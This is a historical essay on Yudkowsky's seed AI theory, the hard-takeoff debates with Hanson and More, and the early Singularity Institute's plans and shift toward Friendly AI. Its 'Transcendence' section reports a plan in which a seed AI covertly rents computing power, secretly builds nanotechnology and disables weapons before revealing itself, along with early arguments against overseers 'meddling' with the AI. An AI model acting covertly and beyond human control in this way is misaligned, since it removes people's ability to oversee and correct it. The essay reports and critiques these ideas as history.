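Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" for an AI that starts below human level and redesigns itself. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he added the step that matters for takeoff, in which the AI uses the intelligence it has gained to redesign itself again. To do this, it must be able to understand and rewrite its own source code, as he wrote in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a group that promoted nanotechnology.

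Understanding code is the hard part, because programs that merely process it are common. An optimising compiler, for example, applies fixed rules to turn a programmer's code into fast machine code. Running it on its own source code may produce a faster compiler, but the new one applies the same rules, so running it again gains nothing.

The first version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* was about half finished at 210 kilobytes, the length of a short book. By September 1999 it had grown to 343 kilobytes. In May 2000 Yudkowsky published a rewritten version of 180 kilobytes and wrote in the announcement, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived."

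Yudkowsky proposed to build the AI from domain modules, or "domdules". Each would hold small pieces of code for dealing with something very general, such as causality, similarity or the AI's own thinking, rather than a store of facts about cars or the French Revolution. His precedent was the neuroscientist David Marr's model of vision, in which the visual system extracts higher and higher-level features from a flat image, passing through an intermediate "2½-D" stage before it represents solid objects. Yudkowsky wanted an equivalent for programming, "2.5D code", so that the AI would perceive a program's structure as directly as people perceive shapes.

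Matt Gingell, who skimmed the document in September 1999, objected that a program able to improve itself in an open-ended way would already have solved the interesting part of the problem. Yudkowsky agreed, replying that writing such a program was the entire problem of seed AI. His argument for a sudden takeoff therefore depends on such a program being written. He had reasons to think that it would improve quickly, but he had only a design for how to create it.

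### Eurisko as precedent and warning

Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, was the closest thing to a working example. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could apply them to one another. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, or of any AI.

Yudkowsky also used Eurisko to answer Emlyn O'Regan, who told him in 1999 that optimising code to make it better at optimising code felt circular and empty. In his example, applying the heuristic "Examine nearby cases" to the heuristic "Investigate extreme cases" produces a new one, "Investigate cases close to extremes". The new heuristic is specific enough to succeed or fail on particular problems, so the program can judge it by its results. He thought self-improvement in general would break down into many small problems of this kind, each with its own measure of success. This is a good answer to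 the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that the program will keep finding useful heuristics.

Eurisko's self-improvement stalled. Yudkowsky wrote that its "great acknowledged lack" was the ability to program new domains. It could improve its rules within the subjects it had but could not equip itself for a different kind of subject. He guessed that a seed AI would stall at a similar point, where further progress required it to understand and redesign its own architecture.

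Eurisko is hard to use as evidence. According to the forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, the program reportedly became world champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits, but Lenat never released the source code, and his introductory paper doesn't make even the main loop clear to a programmer. In 1985, Solomonoff had already cited Eurisko as a failed attempt.

Yudkowsky became more careful about Eurisko too. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a paper that developed his theory of AI further, he acknowledged that Lenat's results were controversial and "may have been mildly exaggerated". He also noted that later AI researchers had hardly reused Eurisko's methods, and that Lenat apparently hadn't either in his next project, Cyc. He guessed that this was because the code was closed and the design too complex for anyone to rebuild in an afternoon. Another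 possible reason is that the methods did not work well outside the cases Lenat had reported, but this is difficult to tell without the code.

### Intelligence, efficiency and power

The model in *Singularity Analysis* has three quantities. Power is the raw computing power available to the AI. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI's software gets out of a given amount of power. Intelligence is the result of the two together. In the short term power is fixed, or has a maximum, even if that maximum is the whole Internet. The loop then runs like this:

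1. The AI uses its intelligence to optimise its own code.
2. The better code is more efficient, so the AI gets more intelligence from the same power.
3. With more intelligence, it can find improvements that it could not find before.
4. It makes those improvements, and the loop repeats.

The outcome depends on how much a small increase in intelligence improves efficiency. If the improvement is very small, each gain is smaller than the last and the AI "bottlenecks". Yudkowsky thought an AI might get through some bottlenecks by searching ten times more widely at a tenth of the speed until it found a way forward. That would not help if the obstacle lay deep in the AI's architecture.

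He called the opposite case the Transcend Point, where each gain in intelligence yields a gain in efficiency that yields an equal or larger gain in intelligence, or at least one large enough to keep the reaction going. The AI might later reach a Singularity Point, where it is smart enough to increase its power as well, for instance by designing better circuits or helping to develop nanotechnology.

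A geometric series makes the difference easier to see. (This is an illustration and is not in Yudkowsky's essay, which describes the loop mostly in words.) Suppose the first improvement raises intelligence by one unit, and that every gain then leads to a further gain *r* times as large. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.5, the AI gains 2 units in all and stalls. If *r* is 0.9 it gains 10, and if *r* is 0.99 it gains 100. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The Transcend Point is where *r* reaches 1.

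The series shows why Yudkowsky expected an AI either to stall or to improve rapidly. Near *r* = 1, a small change in *r* makes an enormous difference to the total. He told Hanson on 8 September that progress is either easy or very hard because the function is "inherently unbalanced", and that slow improvement would come only from human intervention or added power. He described the resulting pattern as one of "sharp snaps and bottlenecks".

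But a snap also requires *r* to move quickly. If programmers improve an AI by hand while *r* rises slowly from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.9, the AI multiplies each of their improvements by 2, then 5, then 10. Progress accelerates, and the programmers have plenty of warning that self-improvement is becoming important before it can sustain itself. Yudkowsky thought *r* would jump and skip this intermediate period, because an AI can only tune its existing parts until it understands its own architecture, and then it can write new abilities or a better AI. He called the claim that this understanding would be the last bottleneck "just a guess".

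The series also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. With *r* at 1.1, it takes 26 rounds to gain 100 units. If a round takes an hour, the AI gains them in just over a day, which is a hard takeoff by Vinge's later threshold. If a round takes a month, it needs more than two years. So an AI could pass the Transcend Point and still have a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he wrote to Hanson that people might be able to watch the snap "in slow motion". He expected short rounds because computers are fast and because he thought an AI would have advantages as a programmer.

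*r* can also change. Suppose it starts at 1.5 but drops by 0.1 every round because the AI makes the easiest improvements first. The gains grow for five rounds, then level off and shrink, and the total comes to about 27 units. This AI passes the Transcend Point, improves sharply and then stops. Yudkowsky called a reaction that died out before it got unimaginably far above human intelligence an "Inflexion Point", but his model gives no way to tell in advance whether an AI's reaction will die out like this.

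### More's objection

More had no doubt that people would build human-level AI. He granted that it would then be easy to speed up, producing what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", but he doubted the jump to something much smarter. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it to a higher level. One AI might think much faster than one person, but a community of people can divide up the work. He thought faster thinking would not make a major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, so enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

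Yudkowsky considered this the best objection anyone had raised, because it was a question about cognitive science and so had an answer. He replied first that an AI with every human ability would exceed human level, because it would also have the fast, accurate calculation that computers already do. He called this the AI Advantage. As an example, he imagined combining the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. This combined Kasparov could wonder how to get his queen to a square, then pause for a fraction of a second while the computer checked a million moves.

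The same would apply to programming. The visual cortex lets people grasp shapes without working through the geometry. They have nothing similar for code, so Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter. He expected an AI with a "codic cortex" to write and debug software far better than the people who built it. This is a strong reason to think that an AI with all human abilities would be a superb programmer. It is a weaker answer to More, because cognitive scientists may lack ideas about what to program, or experiments to choose between ideas, and a codic cortex would help much less with those.

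Yudkowsky then gave a stronger version of More's argument than More had. Nearly all humans have about the same level of intelligence, he wrote, which could be a coincidence or could mark a bottleneck for every kind of mind. "The same place as all the other sentients" was therefore a reasonable guess for where AIs would stop improving. He added that a principle he had formulated himself, Algernon's Law, counted against him. It holds that any simple, major enhancement of human intelligence must carry an evolutionary disadvantage, because otherwise evolution would already have made it.

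He responded that people do not design their own neural circuits. Genes produce the process that wires the brain, and this process is far less intelligent than the person who results. Human intelligence never feeds back into it, so humans lack the loop in his model, and a limit on human brains need not apply to a mind that can rewrite itself. This reasonable point removes one reason to expect an AI to stop at human level, but it is not evidence that the AI would get past it.

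He also claimed that human intelligence is easy to enhance by giving more neurons to a particular ability. He assigned this a high probability based on "personally witnessed evidence", which nobody else could check as he presented it. He conceded that the claim would be difficult to prove without further experiments.

### The bottleneck he conceded

The essay also describes a scenario in which More is right for several years. This scenario depends on how much computing power the first seed AI needs.

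Yudkowsky first supposed that human programmers are much worse than evolution at using computing power. A crude, barely conscious seed AI might then need a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once it learned to use that power as efficiently as the brain does, it would need only 1% of its hardware to maintain its old level of intelligence and could use the other 99% to become smarter. A less efficient first program would therefore make a larger and more sudden jump in intelligence later.

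If programmers are *more* efficient than evolution, the seed AI might reach roughly human ability on a tenth of a brain's power. It might then have no waste to recover and no spare hardware to expand into, and it might be unable to write better code than its creators had. Its intelligence would then stay at the human level through two or three further doublings of computing power, or three to six years at a doubling time of eighteen months to two years. Yudkowsky insisted that the AI would break through eventually, within ten years at most. He considered the scenario possible only if intelligence, efficiency and power were related in exactly the right way, and he estimated that the snap would begin below human level and pass it rapidly.

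More had also argued that even a superintelligence would need money, cooperation from people and companies, and time for physical work, unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrived first. In Yudkowsky's account, the snap carries the AI far enough to create nanotechnology itself. As Yudkowsky understood Drexler's work, solving a set of research problems would be enough to build a first replicator with existing equipment, such as a machine that makes proteins to order. More and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about how slow institutions are than about whether an AI could bypass them, and Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for his answer.

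### Hanson's dispute over comparisons

Hanson asked what Yudkowsky based his conclusions on, if not other cases of growing intelligence. He thought human history was a relevant case. If intelligence is how much someone knows and can do, as a six-year-old might judge it, people today are vastly more intelligent than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. People tried the easy and valuable improvements first, and those that remained were harder or less valuable, which offset the advantage of being smarter. The whole economy improved together, mostly by accumulating small changes. Hanson asked why one isolated AI should find a long stream of big, easy improvements.

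Yudkowsky replied that nothing in nature enhances itself the way a seed AI would. Evolution optimises humans, which he described as "A" being optimised by "B", while a seed AI would optimise itself, or "C" being optimised by "C". He wrote that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work. But he also argued from history in the same message. He described the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as a sudden leap after a long period of stability, and AI research as a few big wins in a wasteland of failures. His examples from AI included neural networks, Marr's work on vision and Eurisko.

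Hanson noticed the inconsistency, and in his answer of 10 September he also attacked the examples. He argued that if most progress in AI came from half a dozen insights, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else, which was very far from the truth. He added that Lenat had drawn the opposite lesson from Eurisko. Yudkowsky had concluded that the stalled program lacked an architectural insight, while Lenat concluded that it lacked knowledge. Lenat thought researchers had already found most of the big wins and that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, which he set out to do in Cyc.

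Hanson answered that human cultures are as "self-enhancing" as Yudkowsky could want, since they change themselves by choosing what adults teach the young. This reply only partly works, because cultural change gives people better knowledge and tools but leaves their brains much as they were, while a seed AI could alter the equivalent of its brain. Culture does show that a process can keep improving itself for thousands of years without a sudden takeoff.

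Hanson's point about the Cro-Magnons is harder to answer. Even if they appeared suddenly, he wrote, their numbers did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. The breakthrough let them grow faster, but the results took far longer to accumulate. He could find several historical jumps in growth rates but no comparable jump in levels, and even a very high new growth rate was a long way from "AI gods in a few weeks". His own forecast, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), came from economic data. He argued that the world economy has a slow and a fast growth mode, and that historical trends suggested a move to the fast mode in roughly another 150 years. A new technology might bring that move forward, but only by greatly raising the return on investment. His data came from economies in which people did almost all of the thinking, so it could not show what would happen when machines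 did it.

A week later Hanson asked which comparisons Yudkowsky would accept, and suggested ten, including the growth of cities, scientific progress and the experience of particular learning programs. "None, of course," Yudkowsky replied. This was more consistent than his earlier position, because he now rejected comparisons that favoured a Singularity as well as those that counted against it, but it meant that his whole case depended on his understanding of a machine that nobody had built.

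### Nothing measured

Nobody had measured any of the relationships in the model. There was no agreed scale for measuring an AI's intelligence, no curve relating intelligence to efficiency, and no estimate of *r* for any program, including Eurisko. People had figures for the growth of computing power, but the snap was supposed to happen while power stayed the same.

Yudkowsky was fairly open about this. He called *Singularity Analysis* "a series of educated guesses" and wrote to Hanson that his theory had advanced far enough to disprove things but not to prove them. His message of 17 September lists assumptions that arguments for a Singularity usually need. One is the claim More and Hanson were disputing, that intelligence above a certain level can rapidly improve itself or design a successor. The message also lists five arguments against a Singularity to which he had no answer. They include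 nuclear war and the possibility that any superintelligence would commit suicide, but not the bottleneck at human level, which he had conceded ten days earlier.

Yudkowsky wrote that if the Singularity came through changes to human brains rather than through AI, his description of a seed AI and the conclusions he drew from it would be "totally irrelevant".

There was still nothing to measure three years later, in 2001, when Yudkowsky named the first two milestones for a seed AI in *Milestones for GISAI*. The first was for the parts to work in isolation, and the second was for them all to work together to produce a single thought that the programmers had planned in advance. Around 2006, his website carried a note that he no longer considered the theory in his 2002 paper useful for building AI.

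### How a seed AI differs from a trained neural network

Programmers would have written a seed AI's abilities largely by hand, as source code that both they and the AI could read. AI companies now build neural networks instead. Their programmers write a comparatively short training program, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well on its training data. The network's abilities are in those numbers, which neither the engineers nor the network can read as they would source code, so even a network with excellent programming skills can't rewrite the part of itself that does the reasoning.

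Yudkowsky had rejected this approach in advance. He wrote in 1999 that a seed AI was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". In 2002 he blamed much of AI's past failure on the search for a single essence of intelligence, and remarked that early neural networks had at most the parallel architecture of an earthworm's brain. He underestimated how much researchers could get from general learning methods and a lot of computing power. He was closer to right when he called source code the natural domain of AI, since programming has become one of the things today's neural networks do best.

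Self-improvement is still possible with neural networks, but it is less direct. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines the term as an AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. A network can instead help write the training program, prepare the data and run experiments for its successor. Training the successor then takes many chips and weeks or months for the largest models. Each round therefore uses a lot of computing power, which Yudkowsky held fixed, and takes much longer than editing a program.

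Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours. Task length therefore increased about 180-fold in two years. Engineers and additional computing power contributed to this increase, and Yudkowsky said these two things could produce improvement without a self-sustaining loop. So the figures can't show what *r* would be for a model improving itself alone.

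## The charters and plans of the first singularitarian organisations

Yudkowsky began looking for people to build his seed AI while it was still only a design. He opened a mailing list for them in April 1999, published a book-length plan in January 2000, and founded a non-profit with two others that July. In his documents for these projects, he planned for a sudden takeoff and mostly no longer argued about whether one would happen.

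### How "Singularitarian" came to mean an activist

The word "Singularitarian" is older than any of these organisations. Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian movement, reportedly coined it in 1991, though the date is uncertain. More (2001) had still not included it in his glossary of Extropian coinages that December, but mentioned it as one of the obvious omissions.

Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) quoted an older definition of a Singularitarian, someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history", and replaced it. By his definition, a Singularitarian thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to that end. According to his later account, reproduced on a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, Plus had not done much with the word, so Yudkowsky asked him for "ownership"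 of it, and Plus agreed.

Yudkowsky rated activism in rough percentages: 25% for helping when a chance came along, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning and creating them. He also required Singularitarians to treat the Singularity as a natural event that people would bring about with technology. They had to accept the same fate as the rest of humanity, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind.

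None of these requirements concerned the speed of the change. Yudkowsky thought someone who expected only very rapid economic growth should probably act much like someone who expected superintelligences to turn the planet into computers. So a self-described Singularitarian in 2000 wanted to help create superhuman intelligence but did not necessarily expect a hard takeoff.

### A mailing list for people with resources

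Yudkowsky's *LIST* (1999) announced the Singularitarian mailing list to the Extropians on 5 April 1999 and included its charter. The list opened on Sunday 11 April. (The charter gives the date as Sunday 11 March, which was a Thursday. A third-party wiki page, the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, repeats the mistake.)

According to the charter, Singularitarians wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky called the Extropians list the new list's parent. He reported complaints that the older list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor messages. He wanted the new list to attract "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers, as well as enthusiasts with spare time and no money.

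He therefore vetted every applicant. Candidates could send the first message they meant to post, or a link showing why he should want them to join. Singularitarians had plenty of brains and little money, so he expected to admit "any random millionaire" who was interested, while holding poorer applicants to strict standards of reasoning, relevance and spelling. Four days after the announcement, he answered a question about whether the list was only for rich people. He wrote in *Singularitarians policy* (1999) that it was also for volunteers, writers, students and researchers, but that it had to be good enough for people whose time was valuable to read it.

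Members could label their messages with topic codes. MEME, the first code in the charter, was for popularising the Singularity, including data on how people reacted to the idea, advice on interviews and places to publish. BUSI was for business proposals and PROJ for other projects. Anyone who wanted to announce that "Singularitarians believe" something could hold a VOTE and needed at least 80% support.

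The charter barred discussion of ethics, philosophy and whether a future was desirable in principle. A member could publish an opinion, someone could respond, and the author could answer once, but any further argument had to move to the Extropians list or wait a week and be written up as an article. These rules suited people who had already made up their minds and wanted to get on with the work. They also prevented long exchanges like the one in which Hanson and More had pressed Yudkowsky for evidence the previous September.

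The charter also included a request that members treat messages as semi-confidential unless the writer had marked them public, so the list's aims are much easier to document than what its members did there.

### Why the deadline was 2010

On 28 April 1999, 17 days after the list opened, Yudkowsky wrote in his notes that he might be able to map out the full path to the Singularity. In September, in his message *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), he asked the Extropians how the Extropy and Foresight institutes had found their first funders and volunteers. On 1 January 2000 he announced the result, *The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010, though he wrote in the plan that 2005 would be better.

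These dates were deadlines, not forecasts. Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current pace if nobody intervened and none of the others arrived first. He put human-level AI at 2020, uploading at 2040, and advanced nanotechnology at 2010 or earlier. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's 1995 prediction of 2015 and moved it earlier after reports of breakthroughs and new investment.

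He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to war, and thought such a war could kill everyone, though he admitted that he found the specific descent into chaos hard to picture. His sources included a discussion of "nanowar" on the Extropians list. He argued that nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons that make nuclear war unlikely. He therefore thought AI had to arrive about ten years ahead of schedule, which he considered possible because AI research was easy to invest in and accelerate. He thought uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology and could not catch up.

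He reasoned about such choices by multiplying the probability of each future by its value, adding up the results for each possible action, and choosing the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while for another the chances are 20% and 45%. He did not assign values, but if the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar −1 and anything else 0, the first action scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the second 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes the Singularity less likely.

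Yudkowsky concluded that humanity could not "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity it got. He wrote that he never did the arithmetic and only needed the relative quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. But his case for hurrying depended heavily on one of those quantities, the date of nanotechnology. If military nanotechnology was thirty years away instead of ten, there was time to be choosy about the first superintelligence. The weapons he feared had not appeared by 2020.

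### A takeoff small enough to hide

The deadline also required a fast takeoff, because a merely human-level AI in 2010 would not stop a war. Yudkowsky described the last stage of the plan, which he called Transcendence, roughly as follows:

1. The seed AI makes a leap in creativity and runs up against the limits of its hardware.
2. If the Institute's own computers are too weak, it quietly rents better ones, perhaps for a few days and a couple of million dollars.
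3. The AI redesigns itself and passes human level quickly.
4. Using a small laboratory in the Institute's basement, it develops nanotechnology, which takes between a couple of hours and a couple of weeks.
5. Microscopic machines spread unnoticed, probably for a few more hours, until there are enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots.
6. The AI reveals itself.

The plan could work for a small non-profit only if the takeoff was short. Years of computing would have cost far more than a few days of it, and years of visible progress would have attracted competitors and governments. Yudkowsky knew this. He thought the AI was unlikely to stop at human level, but wrote that if it did, the group would "have to grit our teeth, go public" and hope for the best.

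He based his case for a fast takeoff mainly on *Singularity Analysis*. He also argued that Cro-Magnons are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, so a mind reaching human level should make a sharp jump in programming ability. Yet he had told Hanson in 1998 that he accepted no historical comparisons. He estimated the speed of nanotechnology but warned that he was no expert and could be "totally off base". Committing to a plan is good evidence that someone believes its assumptions, but it does not make those assumptions better supported.

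Secrecy also shaped his attitude to government. He wanted the group to keep copies of its work in several offshore locations and to be ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. He thought contributors might eventually have to work anonymously. He had dropped an earlier plan to run the final program across the Internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulation or protest.

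### Donors, programmers and readers

Yudkowsky expected most of the money to come from a few wealthy people, ideally in Silicon Valley, where he hoped to become the favourite charity of "every technomillionaire". He ruled out venture capital because he thought investors would insist on proprietary software and would not accept that profit was a side effect. His estimates of what different amounts would buy were, he warned, guesses even as to the order of magnitude:

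| Funding | What the Institute could do |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Gain non-profit status, appoint a board and apply for grants |
| About $100,000 to $1 million | Run one or two projects with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Employ development teams and writers, hold conventions |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Reach the Singularity, with large-scale publicity and research |

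He planned to recruit programmers through open-source development, in which volunteers improve freely available code. They would first help with a new programming language, Flare, and then with a basic AI system, Aicore. The AI would begin as an aid to programmers, finding bugs and reducing the cost of software. He reasoned that companies would have a strong motive to adopt it, since information technology accounted for half of American capital spending. An industry would then grow up around it and produce the tools and skills for a seed AI. He did not expect many users for four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic", but that left six years for the rest of the plan.

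The publicity strategy built on Yudkowsky's 1996 pamphlet. That year he had told the Extropians that they were "packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". By 2000 he had divided the strategy into stages and added numerical estimates. At first he wanted founders, funders, writers and exceptional programmers. He assumed that it would take at least a thousand readers to produce one useful Singularitarian, or perhaps a hundred if they already liked such ideas. He named the website Slashdot and the magazines *Mondo 2000*, *Analog* and *F&SF* as places to find them.

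A "Silicon Crusade" would come next, with articles in *Wired* and well-known supporters. He had decided not to approach these people directly because most discouraged unsolicited contact, so the group would have to publish articles and wait for them to get in touch. It would address the general public only if it had to, since he thought it might be best to reach the Singularity without it ever becoming a public policy issue.

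Yudkowsky decided how much to tell each audience using a scale of "future shock levels", which measures how much future technology a person is comfortable with. Writers should try not to take readers up more than two levels at once. Magazine articles would be "first-step" documents that referred interested readers to websites such as *Staring Into the Singularity*, which would lead them to the technical papers. His rule for leaving things out was "invariance under the whole story", meaning that someone who later read everything should not feel that the first article had been a lie. He could therefore be vague about what a superintelligence would do, but he could not describe a group of enhanced humans making helpful discoveries, because he expected something much more drastic. The rule still allowed readers to imagine something milder than he expected, and he counted on their doing so.

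Yudkowsky advised writers to leave some ideas out of articles for newcomers, including the argument for takeoff. Such articles, he wrote, should mention AI and nanotechnology but not the positive feedback that would make the change explosive. He made an exception for writers who needed to shock readers quickly. They could use his old doubling argument, reduced to the question of what happens once AIs do the research that speeds up computers. He found this fairly effective, although he had conceded to Hanson in 1998 that the argument was only an illustration. He was recommending it for its effect on people who had not examined it, so its later popularity is weak evidence that it persuaded those who had.

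### The Singularity Institute and the SL4 list

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later MIRI) on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses supplied the initial funding, and Yudkowsky became its research fellow. He had not wanted to run an organisation, and had appealed in the plan for a founder with more drive and charisma.

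By September, Yudkowsky had declared large parts of the Institute's plan obsolete. In January he had written that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. He now thought an AI industry might be unnecessary, and the Institute intended to build the seed AI with a private team instead of open-source volunteers. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, citing the second version of his own design. No one had yet built a program that could show whether the new estimate was better than the old one.

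The Institute's aim stayed the same. That September Natasha Vita-More, a prominent Extropian, asked whether it meant to research the coming Singularity or "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky replied. "We're here to build the superintelligence." He wrote that the group had refined its analysis enough to know that this was the most promising course, and that time was valuable. Atkins, signing as a director, added that someone else, John Smart, was running the conferences and spreading the ideas.

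The SL4 mailing list began on 6 February 2000. Its name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of Yudkowsky's scale, where people are comfortable with the idea of superintelligence. The list covered existential risks as well as AI and transhumanism. Its rules were written for subscribers who already knew the basics. In a February 2002 notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky reminded newcomers that SL4 preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". Newcomers could read the *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, edited by Gordon Worley, though it too was written for people with some familiarity with transhumanism. By May 2011 SL4 had fallen out of use, and former subscribers were discussing how to preserve its archive.

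### From speed to safety

In early 2000 Yudkowsky considered interference with the AI a greater danger than the AI itself. The plan's "nightmare scenario" was a board of directors that lost its nerve at the last minute and demanded "unworkable Asimov Laws", fixed rules like those governing the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He wanted to leave decisions about the AI's goals to whoever understood it best. To protect the engineers, he proposed that the Institute publish its accounts and salaries and let staff leave with the code. He counted "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks that had to be taken.

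One reason for this confidence was his view of morality. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he recalled having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that this would take the form of kindness and love. He still thought a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical but no longer claimed to know what form its ethics would take, and wrote that "the invention of Friendly AI" had complicated matters. The surviving text includes revisions from 19 April 2001, the day after he released a draft of his work on Friendly AI, so he may have added the passage then.

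He published the full version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), on 15 June 2001. Friendly AI, as he defined it, meant producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AIs advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He used the expectation of a fast takeoff to argue for building in benevolence from the beginning:

1. AIs may pass far beyond human level, very quickly by human standards.
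2. Safeguards that depend on an AI's limited intelligence, or on its believing something false, may work for a while but will then fail.
3. It is prudent to assume that nobody can restrain such an AI by force.
4. Its own goals must therefore be benevolent, and must remain so as it improves.

The second and third steps depend on how capable the AI becomes, not how quickly it gets there. A superintelligence that took thirty years to develop could still see through a deception. Speed makes the problem harder because it leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. So a person could reject hard takeoff and still accept most of the case for Friendly AI.

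Yudkowsky still opposed simple prohibitions, but he now offered an alternative: an AI that understood what its programmers were trying to achieve and could correct their errors. Ideally, he thought, it would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had got "friendly" wrong. He discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and kills everyone by converting the solar system into computing hardware. He argued that people recognise at once that this is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood human judgement would too. The AI would still have to be made to act on what it understood, and much of the document concerns the design of its goals.

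This was a large change from the plan's attitude, but the Institute kept trying to build a superintelligence. The contents page of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs, and "selective support" with a plus sign. When the Institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* carried its announcement, which listed both seed AI and Friendly AI as subjects of its work. The Institute's long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly, but its activist programme had gained a second aim, as it was beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects".

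According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the Institute's tax returns give its original mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Organisations file returns after the year they cover, so this wording does not show that safety was a founding aim. The stated mission gradually changed, becoming the development of "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI in 2007 and, by 2010, including support for a research community and improving humanity's chance of surviving future technologies.

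Yudkowsky also kept changing the theory. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) updated his account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. He joked in the introduction that the paper would not be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that it had taken two days.

### The Summits and their funders

The Institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, which put it close to the donors it had planned to attract. Peter Thiel, a technology investor, matched donations up to $100,000 in a fundraiser that winter and joined the Institute's board of advisers in February 2006. On 13 May 2006, the Institute held its first Singularity Summit, a one-day public conference at Stanford University.

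The Institute held a Summit every year until 2012. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2012 Summits took place in the Bay Area, and the 2009 and 2011 Summits in New York. The speakers included Kurzweil, academic AI researchers and the Institute's own staff, and some of the meetings there contributed to the founding of AI laboratories. In December 2012, the Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation.

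Its fundraisers remained small by the plan's standards. If donors used all of Thiel's matching offer, the Institute raised $200,000. In November 2009, it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than Thiel's whole offer. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, the investor Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000, which would have brought that fundraiser's total to $250,000. One fundraiser is not a year's income, but these totals belong in the second row of Yudkowsky's table. He had thought that the final stage would need at least several hundred times as much.

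### What came of the plans

The technical programme produced little of what was planned. The Institute started work on Flare in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. The deadlines of 2005 and 2010 passed without a seed AI. AI programming tools later became a large business, much as Yudkowsky had hoped, but they use neural networks, which he had rejected, and their makers did not need Flare or Aicore. He had identified a promising market, but the tools' later success does not show that he helped to create it.

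In a message that the Foresight Institute published, Aaron Davidson wrote that he and David Gobel had formed Vastmind, a distributed-computing company, "as a result of discussions" on the Extropians and Singularitarian lists. This is better evidence of the lists' influence than a charter, because Davidson said that the discussions led to the company. But Vastmind was a small company, and he did not attribute its founding to the argument about takeoff.

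The Singularity Institute's publicity probably had more effect than its software, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the groups around it. The Foresight Institute's website described Yudkowsky as a senior associate, and its chairman, Drexler, praised *Creating Friendly AI* in a blurb at the front. The SL4 chats took place on the Extropy Institute's server. *everything-list and the Singularity* (Dai, 2010) described a similar overlap with a mailing list Dai had founded to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Many people at the Singularity Institute had followed that list for years, and two of the thinkers whose papers had inspired it, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, had joined the Institute's advisory board. By then, Dai spent most of his online discussion time on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had founded.

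Dai also counted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber as having effectively declared himself a Singularitarian because he had spoken at the 2009 Summit. This test is much looser than Yudkowsky's, since people can speak at a conference without supporting its organisers' programme. Because these groups shared so many members, finding the case for hard takeoff on several lists does not mean that several communities had reached it independently.

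## How books, blogs and scholarly papers restated the idea from 2005 on

Ray Kurzweil brought the Singularity to a wide public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted a transition lasting years rather than a sudden takeoff. He expected a computer to pass for a human in conversation by 2029. He put the Singularity in 2045, when he thought the machine intelligence built in one year would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. That left sixteen years for a transition that Yudkowsky, in 1998, had expected to take between an hour and a year.

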